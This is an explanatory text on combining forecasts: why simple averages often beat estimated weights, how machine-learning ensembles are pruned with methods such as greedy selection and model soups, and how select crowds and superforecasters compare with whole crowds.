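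Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, studied economic growth from 1959 to 1999, using up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts based on individual predictors were unstable and, on average, did worse than a standard model that used only past growth. Combinations often did better than that model, and the most successful ones, such as the simple average, depended least on the forecasts' recent performance. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), Stock and Watson coined the term "forecast combination puzzle".

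The most common explanation is estimation error. Optimal weights require information about how precise the forecasts are and how they depend on each other, while a simple average, as Clemen and Winkler (1986) note, requires neither. Kang (1986), in *Unstable Weights in the Combination of Forecasts*, found that estimated weights were generally so unstable that the combinations often did no better than a simple average or some of the individual forecasts. Winkler and Clemen (1992), in *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, also identified this instability as an important reason for the poor performance of weighted averages. According to Huang and colleagues, Winkler and Clemen found it particularly severe when two forecasters were almost equally accurate and their errors were highly correlated.

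Suppose two unbiased forecasters are equally accurate and their errors correlate at 0.9. The best weights are 0.5 each. If someone estimates the weights from 30 past forecasts, each estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.4, and one of them is negative about one time in five. With a correlation of 0.99, the standard deviation is about 1.3, so weights such as 1.8 and −0.8 are not unusual. Because of this instability, Perrone and Cooper recommend removing near-duplicate networks before estimating weights, and they say the gain in stability outweighs any information lost.

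Claeskens and colleagues show how unstable weights affect accuracy. If someone estimates the weight w on data that are independent of the current forecasts, y₁ and y₂, the variance of the combined forecast is

variance using the average value of w + var(w) × var(y₁ − y₂)

The second term is the error added by estimating the weights, which a simple average avoids. If the estimated weights are correlated with the current forecasts, the combination can also be biased, even when both forecasts are unbiased.

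In the example above, the estimated weights vary wildly but add only about 4 percent to the expected squared error. Two forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.9 usually give similar answers, so it matters little how the weight is divided between them.

In simulations with two forecasts and 30 past observations, Claeskens and colleagues found a similar increase in error from estimating the weights when the forecasts were about equally accurate. The error variance was 3 to 4 percent higher with estimated optimal weights than with the simple average. Estimating the weights lowered the error when one forecast was much better than the other. In the most unequal case, the error variance was 2.28 with estimated optimal weights and 2.71 with the simple average, a reduction of about 16 percent.

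Most of that gain was available without estimating the correlation. Weights based only on the two variances gave 2.32 in the most unequal case, and they were almost as good as the simple average when the forecasts were equally accurate. Older results from real forecasts agree with this. Clemen's review describes a 1974 study by Newbold and Granger in which weights that depended on estimated correlations performed poorly, and a later study that reached the same conclusion. The correlations contain useful information, but short records are often too noisy to use it.

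Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the potential gain from better weights is small. *Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) examined that gain using forecasts of US economic growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The forecasters had similar error variances, and every pair's errors were positively correlated. Elliott and Liao generated random correlation patterns with these features and kept only those for which the best weights were not negative. In the vast majority, perfect weights would have reduced the squared error by less than 5 percent.

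Estimating weights for m forecasters from T past forecasts raises the expected squared error by a proportion of about (m − 1)/T, even in favourable conditions. For seven forecasters and 100 past forecasts, that is 6 percent. Elliott and Liao found that this added error exceeded the potential gain in nearly all of their simulated cases, and in about 90 percent of them with 200 past forecasts. They also tested 6,648 trios of forecasters from the survey who had predicted more than 40 of the same periods. The simple average beat estimated weights on new data for about half of the trios.

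Changes over time make the problem worse. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* describes work showing that weights based on past accuracy may do worse than a simple average when all the models are imperfect and the economy changes abruptly. This may be relevant to Stock and Watson's results, which they found hard to explain with theories that assume a stable environment.

Small differences in accuracy are also hard to detect. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that two combinations of the same forecasts need surprisingly different weights before their accuracy differs meaningfully. Claeskens and colleagues quote Smith and Wallis (2009), who wrote that the simple average's advantage in one of Stock and Watson's examples has "no practical significance". The forecast combination puzzle is therefore good evidence that complicated weights often aren't worth the trouble, even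 though it only weakly supports the claim that simple averages are much better.

Elliott and Liao looked for the correlation patterns in which a simple average does worst compared with the best weights, assuming equal variances, no negative correlations and no negative weights. In these patterns, it is best to drop some forecasters and average the rest. The retained forecasters have uncorrelated errors, while the dropped ones are nearly copies of one another, so a simple average counts their shared opinion many times.

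They simulated such groups with 100 past forecasts and compared the simple average, estimated weights and the subset with the lowest past error. When the best choice was to keep two of eight forecasters, the chosen subset had a mean squared error of 1.53 on new data, compared with 1.61 for estimated weights and 1.74 for the simple average. When the best choice was to keep seven, the simple average had the lowest error, at 1.16, compared with 1.21 for the chosen subset and 1.23 for estimated weights. An error of 1 was unavoidable in both cases because part of the outcome was unpredictable. Selection beat the simple average when there was a lot of duplication to remove, but not when the best choice was to drop just one forecaster.

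### Testing whether to leave the simple average

Huang and colleagues developed a statistical test of whether a particular set of weights, or a selected subset, is likely to beat the simple average.

The test uses each judge's past errors to estimate the judges' biases and their error covariance matrix. It then finds the true values most likely to have produced these estimates, among all those for which the simple average would be more accurate than the proposed weights. Finally, it calculates the probability of getting results at least as unlikely as the observed ones if those values were true. If this probability is below a chosen threshold, such as 5 percent, the user can switch to the proposed weights. Otherwise, the user keeps the simple average.

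This makes the test cautious with short records. In one example, two unbiased judges have error variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.2. The ideal weights would reduce the expected squared error by more than a third, from 1.45 with the simple average to 0.91. But Huang and colleagues simulated ten past judgments from each judge, tested the estimated optimal weights, and got a probability of 34 percent, far too high to reject the simple average.

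They then compared their test with cross-validation, which repeatedly estimates the weights on part of the past data and scores them on the rest. They simulated five judges with between 32 and 256 past judgments each. In half the simulations equal weights were best, and in the other half the best weights ranged from about 0.44 down to 0.06. They used another 1,000 judgments to check whether the weighted combination or the simple average was better. Choosing the weighted combination counted as a hit when it was better and as a false alarm when the simple average was better.

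For the rule that averages only the top three judges, the test had a false alarm rate of 3.2 percent and a hit rate of 85.8 percent. Cross-validation did worse on both, with rates of 9.2 percent and 82.7 percent. The amount of past data made a large difference. The next table combines results for the top-three rule and three other methods, including optimal weights.

| Past judgments per judge | False alarms: test | False alarms: cross-validation | Hits: test | Hits: cross-validation |
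|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7.5% | 20.2% | 52.8% | 62.5% |
| 64 | 8.7% | 15.6% | 82.9% | 73.9% |
| 128 | 4.6% | 11.3% | 98.7% | 84.9% |
| 256 | 2.4% | 7.5% | 99.9% | 91.0% |

With 32 judgments, the test missed nearly half of the opportunities to improve on the simple average, but cross-validation recommended a worse combination in about a fifth of the cases where the simple average was better. With 64 or more, the test did better on both measures.

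The comparison favours the test in one respect, because the test assumes that errors follow a multivariate normal distribution (the bell curve extended to several correlated variables), and Huang and colleagues generated their simulated judgments from that distribution. Cross-validation doesn't need this assumption, so its disadvantage might be smaller with real judges.

The test also did poorly with four other methods, which often produced weights close or equal to those of the simple average. Its false alarm rates for these ranged from 41 to 62 percent, compared with 35 to 37 percent for cross-validation. These rates are less serious than they sound, because a wrong choice adds little error when the two sets of weights are nearly the same, and with more data the simple average was rarely significantly better than these methods.

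Huang and colleagues also applied the test to nine forecasters of inflation and eight of unemployment from the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, each with more than 200 predictions from 1999 to 2018. About 32 past forecasts per person seemed enough to trust optimal weights over the simple average for inflation, while unemployment usually took about 48. A simpler method, which weights people by how much they have improved the group's past accuracy, needed fewer than 32 for inflation and about 40 for unemployment.

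At one forecast per quarter, 32 forecasts would take eight years to collect and 48 would take twelve. A new panel might need even more forecasts, because Huang and colleagues drew their past forecasts at random from the whole period. Even a small sample could therefore include many economic conditions, and some of the forecasts used to set the weights were more recent than those used to test them. They also filled in some missing forecasts and excluded predictions for the crisis years of 2008 and 2009. A real panel would have had to forecast those years too, with weights based only on earlier forecasts.

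## How are subsets of trained models chosen in machine learning?

Trained models can answer thousands of questions with known answers in minutes, whereas a panel of economists may need eight years to build a record long enough to choose from. Machine-learning engineers can therefore see which models fail on which questions. They use this record for ensemble pruning, which means removing models from an ensemble to make it more accurate, reduce the computation it needs, or both.

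### Where the models come from

Bagging is a common way to produce many models. It trains the same kind of model repeatedly, each time on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training data. Boosting, another common method, trains models one after another and focuses each new one on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Engineers can also vary the settings or the type of model. In *Ensemble pruning via an integer programming approach with diversity constraints*, Bastos, de Oliveira and Valle (2022) trained ten types of classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) with different settings and random seeds to produce pools of 40 to 100 models.

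Engineers use labelled examples kept out of training, called validation data, to choose among the models. They then measure the chosen subset's accuracy on separate test data.

A pool of 100 models has about 10³⁰ possible subsets, and a computer that checked a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. Smarter searches can skip most subsets, but finding the best one is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the pool. According to *Ensemble Pruning based on Objection Maximization with a General Distributed Framework* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2018), even finding a subset that is guaranteed to be close to the best is intractable. Most methods therefore look for a good subset without trying to prove that it is the best.

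### Ranking, complementarity and clustering

The simplest method ranks the models by accuracy on the validation data and keeps the top few. It is fast, but it ignores whether the models make the same errors. If one type of model suits the data and the pool contains twenty versions of it with slightly different settings, the top ten may be near-copies.

Ordering by complementarity starts with the most accurate model and then repeatedly adds the one that is right most often where the current group is wrong. This avoids adding near-copies of models already in the group, but a model that helps the group on hard questions may worsen its answers to easy ones.

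Clustering deals directly with duplicate models. Fu et al. (2005) trained neural networks and used k-means, a standard algorithm, to group those with similar outputs. An engineer can then keep the most accurate network from each cluster. However, the engineer has to choose the number of clusters, and this method keeps one network even from a cluster of poor ones.

### Greedy forward selection

The method engineers now use most widely comes from *Ensemble Selection from Libraries of Models* (Caruana et al., 2004). It builds an ensemble one model at a time from a library that may contain thousands. At each step, it tries adding each model in the library to the current ensemble, averages the predictions, and keeps the addition that scores best on the validation data. It can add the same model more than once, which gives that model more weight. The score can be any measure of performance, and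 Caruana et al. tested the method with ten measures on seven problems.

Suppose four models answer six validation questions. The table shows the probability each model gives to the correct answer and the model's Brier score, where lower is better.

| Question | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
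| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Brier score | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.233 | 0.205 |

The method starts with A, which has the best score. The next table shows the ensemble's Brier score after each possible addition.

| Model added | To A | To A and C | To A, A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.153 | **0.130** | 0.131 |
| B | 0.168 | 0.141 | 0.139 |
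| C | **0.137** | 0.156 | 0.137 |
| D | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.143 |

Adding C to A gives the lowest score, 0.137, even though C is the least accurate of the four models, because C does well on the two questions that A gets wrong. The best next step is to add A again, which lowers the score to 0.130. After that, every addition makes the score worse, so the search stops with a weight of two-thirds on A and one-third on C.

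Averaging all four models would score 0.153, no better than A alone. Keeping the two most accurate models, A and B, would score 0.168, because B makes mostly the same mistakes as A. If the method could use each model only once, it would stop after choosing A and C.

The chosen subset also depends on the score used. With equal weights, A and C together give the correct answer a probability above one half on all six questions. Adding A a second time improves the Brier score but makes the ensemble wrong on question 6. A search that counted correct answers would have stopped one step earlier.

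### The first pruning experiments

Early research on pruning was mainly about saving memory. Margineantu and Dietterich (1997), in *Pruning Adaptive Boosting*, describe an ensemble of decision trees for pronouncing English words that took up more space than the dictionary it had learned from. They asked whether a boosted ensemble needed all of its trees, and used ten data sets to compare five ways of choosing which to keep.

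The most obvious method was to keep the trees that boosting produced first, and it did badly. So did choosing trees whose training emphasised the most different examples. Two other methods did best on average. One was a greedy search on held-out data that tried replacing its earlier choices after each addition. The other, Kappa pruning, kept the pairs of trees that agreed least. A fifth method, which kept pairs that were unusually accurate or unusually different, was competitive but gave no control over the number of trees.

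Margineantu and Dietterich found that many ensembles could lose most of their trees and still perform about as well. On four data sets, the greedy search even improved on the full ensemble at some levels of pruning. But on a breast cancer data set, even the lightest pruning by this method considerably hurt performance.

Zhou, Wu and Tang (2002) made a stronger claim in *Ensembling Neural Networks: Many Could Be Better Than All*. They derived the condition under which removing a network does no harm. For a simple average, this condition is Perrone and Cooper's test for adding a network, rearranged for removing one.

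Zhou and colleagues also derived a condition for when a network can be removed from a majority vote on questions with two possible answers. Removing one vote can change the result only when the vote is close. If five networks split 3–2, removing one of the three produces a tie, which Zhou and colleagues count as half an error. Removing one of the two changes nothing. Removing a network therefore does not increase the error if, on the questions where its vote matters, it is wrong at least as often as it is right.

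These conditions show that a subset can beat the full ensemble, but not how often this happens. Checking them for every possible subset also takes a lot of computation, so Zhou and colleagues developed a shortcut called GASEN. It gives each network a random weight, then uses a genetic algorithm to reduce the ensemble's validation error by repeatedly combining and altering the most successful sets of weights. GASEN keeps the networks whose final weights exceed a threshold and gives them equal votes. Zhou and colleagues found that also using the evolved weights in the final combination made overfitting more likely.

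In tests on 20 data sets, GASEN was in most cases more accurate than bagging and boosting and used far fewer networks. One weakness is that the validation examples came from the same data used to train the networks, which can make a network that has memorised its training examples look better than it is.

### Why a more thorough search can do worse

Greedy selection can miss the best subset, so Bastos and colleagues tested whether a more thorough search would improve accuracy. They used integer programming, which represents each model by a variable that is 1 if the model is kept and 0 if it is dropped. A solver then looks for the combination that classifies the most validation examples correctly, ruling out large groups of subsets without checking each one. With a five-minute limit, it found the best subset or came fairly close on all nine data sets.

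The table shows the percentage of test examples that different ensembles classified correctly on four of these data sets, starting from 100 models. Each figure is an average of 100 runs.

| Data set | All models | Greedy search | Integer program | Kappa pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 89.6 | 90.6 | 90.4 | 88.0 |
| Musk molecules | 88.9 | 92.1 | 92.0 | 89.1 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 71.1 | 74.7 | 74.0 | 71.4 |
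| Credit-card default | 82.0 | 82.1 | 82.0 | 82.0 |

Selection helped by more than three percentage points on two of these data sets and made almost no difference on the credit-card data. Across all nine data sets and every pool size, the integer program beat the full ensemble by an average of 0.9 points, compared with 1.2 for the best version of greedy search.

The integer program did better on the validation data but lost more of its advantage on the test data. It overfit, meaning that its subsets looked good partly by luck. Luck inflates the highest score, as in the earlier example of 20 equally good judges, and a search over subsets has far more candidates. If 1,000 subsets were all 80 percent accurate and their errors were independent, the best score on 200 validation questions would be about 89 percent. Real subsets overlap, which reduces this inflation but doesn't remove it. As the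 library grows, the validation score of a greedy search tends to keep rising, while its test score may peak and then fall.

The University of Waikato's *Ensemble selection*, a guide to software for the method of Caruana et al., lists three precautions against overfitting. The search can add the same model more than once, which gives a good model more weight instead of adding a worse one. It can start with several of the most accurate models, so that fewer early choices depend on chance. It can also run many times on random parts of the model library and average the results to form the final ensemble.

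Bastos and colleagues found a clearer advantage for integer programming when they optimized for balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on positive and negative examples. They switched from ordinary accuracy because only 11 percent of examples in their bank-marketing data were positive, so a model that always answered "no" would be 89 percent accurate. Across the nine data sets, balanced accuracy averaged 87 percent for the integer program, 84 percent for the best greedy search and 81 percent for the full ensemble. However, the greedy searches still optimized for ordinary accuracy. The integer program could also choose how many votes a positive verdict required, while the other methods used a simple majority. Some of its gain may therefore have come from a better voting threshold instead of a better subset.

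### Why diversity alone disappoints

Since shared errors limit what averaging can do, choosing the models that differ most seems sensible. Kappa pruning does this with a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer "yes" to 80 percent of questions and agree on 90 percent. If their answers were unrelated, they would still agree on 68 percent, so κ is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Kappa pruning keeps the pairs with the lowest κ.

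Kappa pruning was the worst of the pruning methods in the experiments by Bastos and colleagues, and its average rank was about the same as the full ensemble's. A likely reason is that accurate models can't disagree often. If two models are each right 95 percent of the time, one can be right and the other wrong on at most 10 percent of questions. For two models that are right 60 percent of the time, the limit is 80 percent. Choosing models that disagree therefore tends to select weak ones. Kappa pruning may have done better for Margineantu and Dietterich because their ensembles gave less accurate trees less weight in the vote.

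Other measures of diversity have similar problems. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, studied ten of them and concluded that their usefulness for building real ensembles was doubtful. Shipp and Kuncheva tested ten measures on three-member ensembles, using two data sets, and found that only two correlated reasonably well with the accuracy of the majority vote. One was "double fault", the proportion of questions that both members of a pair get wrong. The other measured how difficult the questions were for the group. Shipp and Kuncheva were not surprised, because both measures depend partly on accuracy.

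Bian and Chen (2019) help explain the weak relationship in *When does Diversity Help Generalization in Classification Ensembles?* by writing a majority vote's error as the members' average error minus a diversity term. This resembles Krogh and Vedelsby's identity for averages, but for votes the diversity term can be negative. Suppose five models split 3–2. If the three are right, the members' average error is 0.4 and the group's error is 0, so disagreement lowers the error by 0.4. If the three are wrong, the average error is 0.6 and the group's error is 1, so the same amount of disagreement raises it by 0.4. A measure based only on how much the models disagree cannot distinguish these cases.

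Bian and Chen found that increasing diversity, as their formula defines it, reduced error on new data effectively only within a few specific ranges. Diversity can still be useful alongside accuracy. When Bastos and colleagues required their integer program to keep a minimum level of diversity, its average accuracy rose by about 0.1 percentage points and it overfitted less.

### Selection in current practice

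Greedy selection remains standard for tabular data, such as spreadsheets of patients or bank customers. *HAPEns* (2026) describes selection after training as a widely adopted part of automated machine-learning systems, and optimizes for hardware cost as well as accuracy. Prior Labs' *greedy_weighted_ensemble*, part of the software for the pretrained model TabPFN, can select the same model more than once. *TabPack* (2026) combines neural networks using a simpler version without repeats. It can build the ensemble after training or rebuild it after each pass through the training data.

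Selection can still overfit the validation data. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular models, built an ensemble from all the models it tested. The models with the best individual results did not always get the most weight, probably because the selection favoured models that did better on the validation data than on the test data.

*Beyond Foundation Models* (2026) measured how noisy validation data affects a related problem, choosing a set of model settings to try on new data sets. It scored each chosen set by its win rate against random sets of the same size. A greedy search that used a single validation split had a win rate 1.4 to 3.1 percentage points lower than a version that resampled both the validation data and the reference results it compared against. Resampling only the validation data, 16 times, closed 60 to 84 percent of this gap.

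### Averaging the models themselves

An ensemble of ten neural networks normally has to run all ten for every question. *Model soups* (Wortsman et al., 2022) avoids this by averaging the networks' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to produce a single network that takes no more computation to run than any of the originals. This can work when all the networks started from the same pretrained network and then received slightly different further training (fine-tuning), so that their weights remain compatible.

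Wortsman and colleagues compared a "uniform soup", which averages the weights of every network, with a "greedy soup", which adds networks one at a time, from most to least accurate on validation data, and keeps each one only if it does not lower the soup's validation accuracy. The greedy soup was more accurate than the uniform soup, which could be less accurate than the best single network. A poor network only adds one bad vote to an ordinary ensemble, but it can do more damage in a soup because averaging its weights with the others' can disrupt the combined network's calculations.

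### Smaller ensembles with the same answers

Pruning can be worthwhile even if accuracy stays the same. Bektas and Can (2025), in *Ensemble Performance Through the Lens of Linear Independence of Classifier Votes*, distinguish the claim that a subset can perform better than the full ensemble from the weaker claim that it can perform similarly. Similar accuracy with a tenth of the trees may be enough for someone running a model on a small device.

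Some recent methods guarantee that the smaller ensemble gives the same answers as the original. It therefore keeps all of the original's mistakes, and its only benefit is that it needs less computation. *Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024) applies this *functionally identical* pruning to boosted trees. *PACE* (Akkerman, Guyard and colleagues, 2026) develops a version that can also create new trees to replace several old ones.

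PACE first looks for a small weighted set of trees that matches the original ensemble on a list of examples. It then searches for an input on which the two give different answers. If it finds one, it adds that input to the list and starts again. If it proves that no such input exists, the smaller ensemble is guaranteed to match the original.

This guarantee can require keeping many models if it covers every possible input. In one test on credit data, it required 58 of an ensemble's 100 small trees. When Akkerman and colleagues ignored inputs on which the original ensemble was nearly undecided, three trees were enough. Their method can also exclude inputs that look unlike real data.

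Creating new trees makes the ensemble smaller but takes longer. With both exclusions in place, pruning alone reduced a 100-tree ensemble for cancer data to eight trees in eight seconds. PACE reduced it to three but took about 20 minutes.

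## Do selected forecasters beat the whole crowd?

People selecting the best human forecasters usually have much less evidence to go on than engineers selecting trained models. Researchers have tested this kind of selection on economic surveys, prediction websites and a fantasy football game. The selected forecasters often did better than the whole crowd, but the result depended heavily on how the researchers scored people and what else they did with the forecasters they selected.

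### Averaging the five best judges

In *The wisdom of select crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick proposed ranking judges by their accuracy on recent questions and averaging the top five. They argued that following the best judge and averaging everyone each work well in some settings and badly in others.

The rule was tested in simulations and on 90 existing data sets, including laboratory estimates and economic forecasts. Select crowds of five were accurate across a wide range of conditions. Their advantage over the whole crowd was modest, so the rule is attractive mainly because it seldom performs very badly.

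The selected group need not have exactly five members. Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, a report on a talk by Soll, describes results for professional economists ranked by their accuracy over the previous five quarters. The average forecast of the ten best was more accurate than that of the whole panel, and adding more economists to the ten made the average worse. Soll recommends the method when there are 30, 40 or even 100 people to ask.

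Using such a small group risks little when errors are highly correlated, because averaging five forecasters is then nearly as good as averaging 50. With correlations of 0.8, five unbiased forecasters would match a panel of 50 if their error variances were only about 4 percent lower than everyone else's. The variances would need to be about 21 percent lower with correlations of 0.4, and 90 percent lower with independent errors. Economists' errors are usually highly correlated, so economic surveys are a favourable place to try the rule.

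### Scoring judges by what they add

A judge's own accuracy doesn't show whether the group needs that judge. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (Budescu and Chen, 2014) instead proposes measuring each judge's contribution, meaning how much worse the crowd's past forecasts would have been without that judge. This is close to Perrone and Cooper's test for removing a network from an ensemble.

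For a question with two possible outcomes, let p be the probability that the crowd's average forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. The crowd's score is

100 − 100 × (1 − p)²

which is 100 for a perfect forecast and 75 for a forecast of 50 percent. A judge's contribution is the crowd's score with the judge minus its score without the judge, averaged over the questions that the judge answered.

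Suppose Dana, Emil and Fay forecast two events. The table shows the probability each gave to the outcome that occurred, and how the crowd's average score changes if that person leaves.

| Judge | Event 1 | Event 2 | Own score | Crowd without judge | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.9 | 0.4 | 81.5 | 81.9 | +1.1 |
| Emil | 0.9 | 0.3 | 75.0 | 84.0 | −1.0 |
| Fay | 0.3 | 0.8 | 73.5 | 78.4 | +4.6 |

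The average of all three judges gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, for a score of 83. Fay has the worst record but makes the largest contribution, because she was right about the event that the others got wrong. Emil has a better record, but he repeats Dana's mistakes. Keeping only the two judges with the best records, Dana and Emil, would lower the score to 78.4, while keeping the two with positive contributions, Dana and Fay, would raise it to 84.

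Budescu and Chen's full method also weights the positive contributors in proportion to their contributions. In this example, Fay would get about 80 percent of the weight and the score would fall to 79.2. Two events are too few to show how much better Fay is than Dana, even if they are enough to suggest keeping both.

Budescu and Chen tested their method on a website where 1,233 volunteers forecast 104 current events, answering an average of about ten each. To reduce the influence of luck, they calculated contributions only for the 420 people who answered at least ten. They predicted each event using weights based on all the other events. The next table shows their scores converted to Brier scores from 0 to 1.

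| Combination | Judges used | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average, everyone | 1,233 | 0.164 |
| Simple average, at least ten answers | 420 | 0.163 |
| Simple average, positive contributors | about 220 | 0.135 |
| Positive contributors, weighted by contribution | about 220 | 0.117 |
| Weighted by own past score | 420 | 0.227 |
| Weighted by own past score, top group only | 220 | 0.199 |

Dropping the people with negative contributions reduced the error by 17 percent, and weighting the rest brought the reduction to 28 percent. Surprisingly, weighting people by their own past scores was worse than ignoring their records. Budescu and Chen argue that judges' forecasts are so highly correlated that nearly everyone does well or badly on the same events, so individual scores are little help in identifying who knows more.

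The volunteers also chose which events to forecast, so someone who answered only easy questions could outscore a more skilled forecaster who answered hard ones. Contribution avoids much of this problem because it compares each forecast with the crowd's forecast on the same event. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against choosing forecasters by raw scores, but scores adjusted for question difficulty might have worked much better.

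A further test used 90 events that the website posted later, with weights updated after each event resolved. The weighted contributors had an average Brier score of 0.121, compared with 0.164 for the simple average, and did better on 71 of the events. They did worse on the 16 economic events, scoring 0.214 to the simple average's 0.163.

Budescu and Chen also applied the method to the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, who give probabilities for several ranges of inflation and economic growth. Someone who gave every range the same probability would have scored 57.2 out of 100. On inflation, the simple average of all forecasters scored only 57.9, and the weighted average of contributors scored 61.0. An equal-weight average of the top six contributors scored 62.6, the highest of any group size, but groups of one or two did worse than the full average. Six was chosen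 by comparing all group sizes on the same forecasts, so its high score is probably partly due to luck.

On growth, the simple average scored 53.4 and the weighted contributors scored 54.5, both below the score for equal probabilities. Selecting forecasters could not make up for knowledge they did not have. Skill also did not carry over reliably between the two subjects, as 41 percent of the forecasters contributed positively on one and negatively on the other.

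### Ten ways of choosing economists

Contribution measures each person against the whole crowd, but a person's value can change as others leave. If two economists make the same useful forecasts, removing either one may do little harm while removing both does a lot. In *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods*, Olsson and Loveday (2015) borrowed a solution from machine learning. Their "decreasing" search starts with everyone, removes the person whose removal most improves the crowd's past accuracy, recalculates the value of those who remain, and repeats until no removal helps. Their "increasing" search is greedy forward selection in which each person can be added only once.

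They compared ten selection methods on forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment from American and European surveys between 1999 and 2013. Combining these variables with different regions, periods and forecast horizons gave 30 trials. The table shows eight of the methods. A ratio below 1 means the selected group had a lower mean squared error than the whole crowd, which averaged about 40 people.

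| Method | Average error ratio | Trials beating the crowd | Average group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy, all earlier quarters | 1.01 | 73% | 2.8 |
| Past accuracy, last four quarters | 0.84 | 87% | 2.6 |
| Increasing search | 0.86 | 80% | 1.5 |
| Decreasing search | 0.74 | 90% | 10.3 |
| Positive contributors, equal weights | 0.89 | 90% | 20.3 |
| Positive contributors, weighted | 0.96 | 87% | 20.3 |
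| Top contributors, equal weights | 0.78 | 90% | 8.1 |
| Top contributors, weighted | 1.22 | 80% | 7.9 |

The two best methods kept eight to ten people on average and gave them equal weights. Ranking people by past accuracy produced groups of only two or three, because the program chose whatever size had done best in the past. Olsson and Loveday think these groups were too small, and note that Mannes and colleagues got the best results with about five to 13 people. Weighting the top contributors turned a 22 percent reduction in error into a 22 percent increase, which resembles what happened to Fay and Dana.

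These gains are probably overstated. Olsson and Loveday based the search and contribution results on records from a single quarter, after finding that this gave the greatest accuracy. The trials also overlap, since they use many of the same economists forecasting related variables.

Timing is a more serious problem. Many of the forecasts were for the current or next calendar year, so consecutive surveys often covered the same year. Someone choosing economists for the second survey could not yet know who had been right in the first. Olsson and Loveday do not describe any delay to allow for this. If they used none, their methods relied on information that a real forecaster would not have had.

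### Selecting thousands from tens of thousands

Economic surveys contain only a few dozen people, so they cannot show whether a much larger select crowd would work. *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, by Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, studies a larger group, the managers of fantasy football teams made up of real players from England's Premier League. Each week, managers name one of their players as captain, and that player's points count double. The researchers treated this choice as a vote for the player who would do best.

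They used data from earlier seasons to predict skill from each manager's average rank and number of seasons played. They then tested the predictions on the 2012/13 season, using 61,635 managers whom they had excluded when fitting the model.

Copying a random manager's captains would have earned 212 points over the season, and copying a random manager from the predicted top 100 would have earned 277. Choosing the captain with the most votes from all 61,635 managers earned about 280. When only the top-ranked managers voted, every group of up to 10,000 earned more than 300, even though 93 percent of the top 10,000 did not pass 300 with their own choices.

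This comparison avoids choosing the winners in hindsight, but it covers only one season. Groups of similar size, such as 5,000 and 5,001, are also almost identical, so the successes at every size up to 10,000 are not independent evidence.

Goldstein and colleagues used a simple model to explain why a smaller crowd can win even when everyone is better than a coin toss. Managers choose between two players, and the manager ranked m is right with probability

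0.5 + 0.3 × 0.98^(m − 1)

The best manager is right 80 percent of the time and the 60th about 59 percent, and their errors are independent. Majority voting is most accurate with the top 61 managers, because lower-ranked managers add more noise than information. If thousands vote, the majority eventually becomes less accurate than the best manager alone. Condorcet's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that all voters are equally accurate.

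### The superforecasters

The best-known attempt to select forecasters took place in a tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government research agency. The Good Judgment Project, a university team, won it by recruiting thousands of volunteers to forecast geopolitical events. After each season, the project ranked most participants by Brier score and those in prediction markets by earnings. It picked the top 2 percent from each experimental group, called them superforecasters, and put them in elite teams for the next season.

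*Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared these elite forecasters with other participants on 136 questions in the fourth season. Some of each group joined team polls, where they discussed the questions with teammates and then gave their own probabilities, which an algorithm combined. Others traded in prediction markets, where a contract paid $100 in play money if an event happened, so its price served as a probability. The table shows average Brier scores on the scale from 0 to 2.

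| System | Other participants | Elite forecasters | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team polls | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) | 23% |
| Prediction markets | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) | 20% |

The elite groups did much better despite being less than a third of the size. The difference between polls and markets was smaller and not statistically significant.

If each season's winners had just been lucky, they would have regressed to the mean the next year, and only about 2 percent would have stayed in the top 2 percent. *Superforecasting*, by Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, and Dan Gardner, reports that about 70 percent of superforecasters stayed there. This figure measures performance. Under the project's rules, superforecasters kept their title unless they dropped out or asked to return to the ordinary groups.

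Skill also carried over from markets to polls. Atanasov and colleagues found that people who had earned elite status by trading in markets were later about as accurate in elite polls as those who had earned it in polls. Only 21 of the newly promoted forecasters in that comparison came from markets, but the result suggests that they had more than a talent for trading.

### How much of the advantage came from selection?

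The project picked superforecasters and averaged their answers, but it also gave them an honorary title, skilled teammates and invitations to workshops with their travel paid. In *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters*, Mellers and colleagues (2015) attribute the superforecasters' performance to ability, skills specific to forecasting, motivation and a better working environment. They conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

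Training and teamwork improve forecasts even without selection. Mellers and colleagues showed this in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014) by randomly assigning participants to different kinds of training and to work alone or in teams. But neither can explain much of the gap in the fourth season, because everyone completed online training before entering the tournament, and the other participants in the polls worked in teams too. In the markets, the elite forecasters traded individually and still had a Brier score 20 percent lower than the other traders'.

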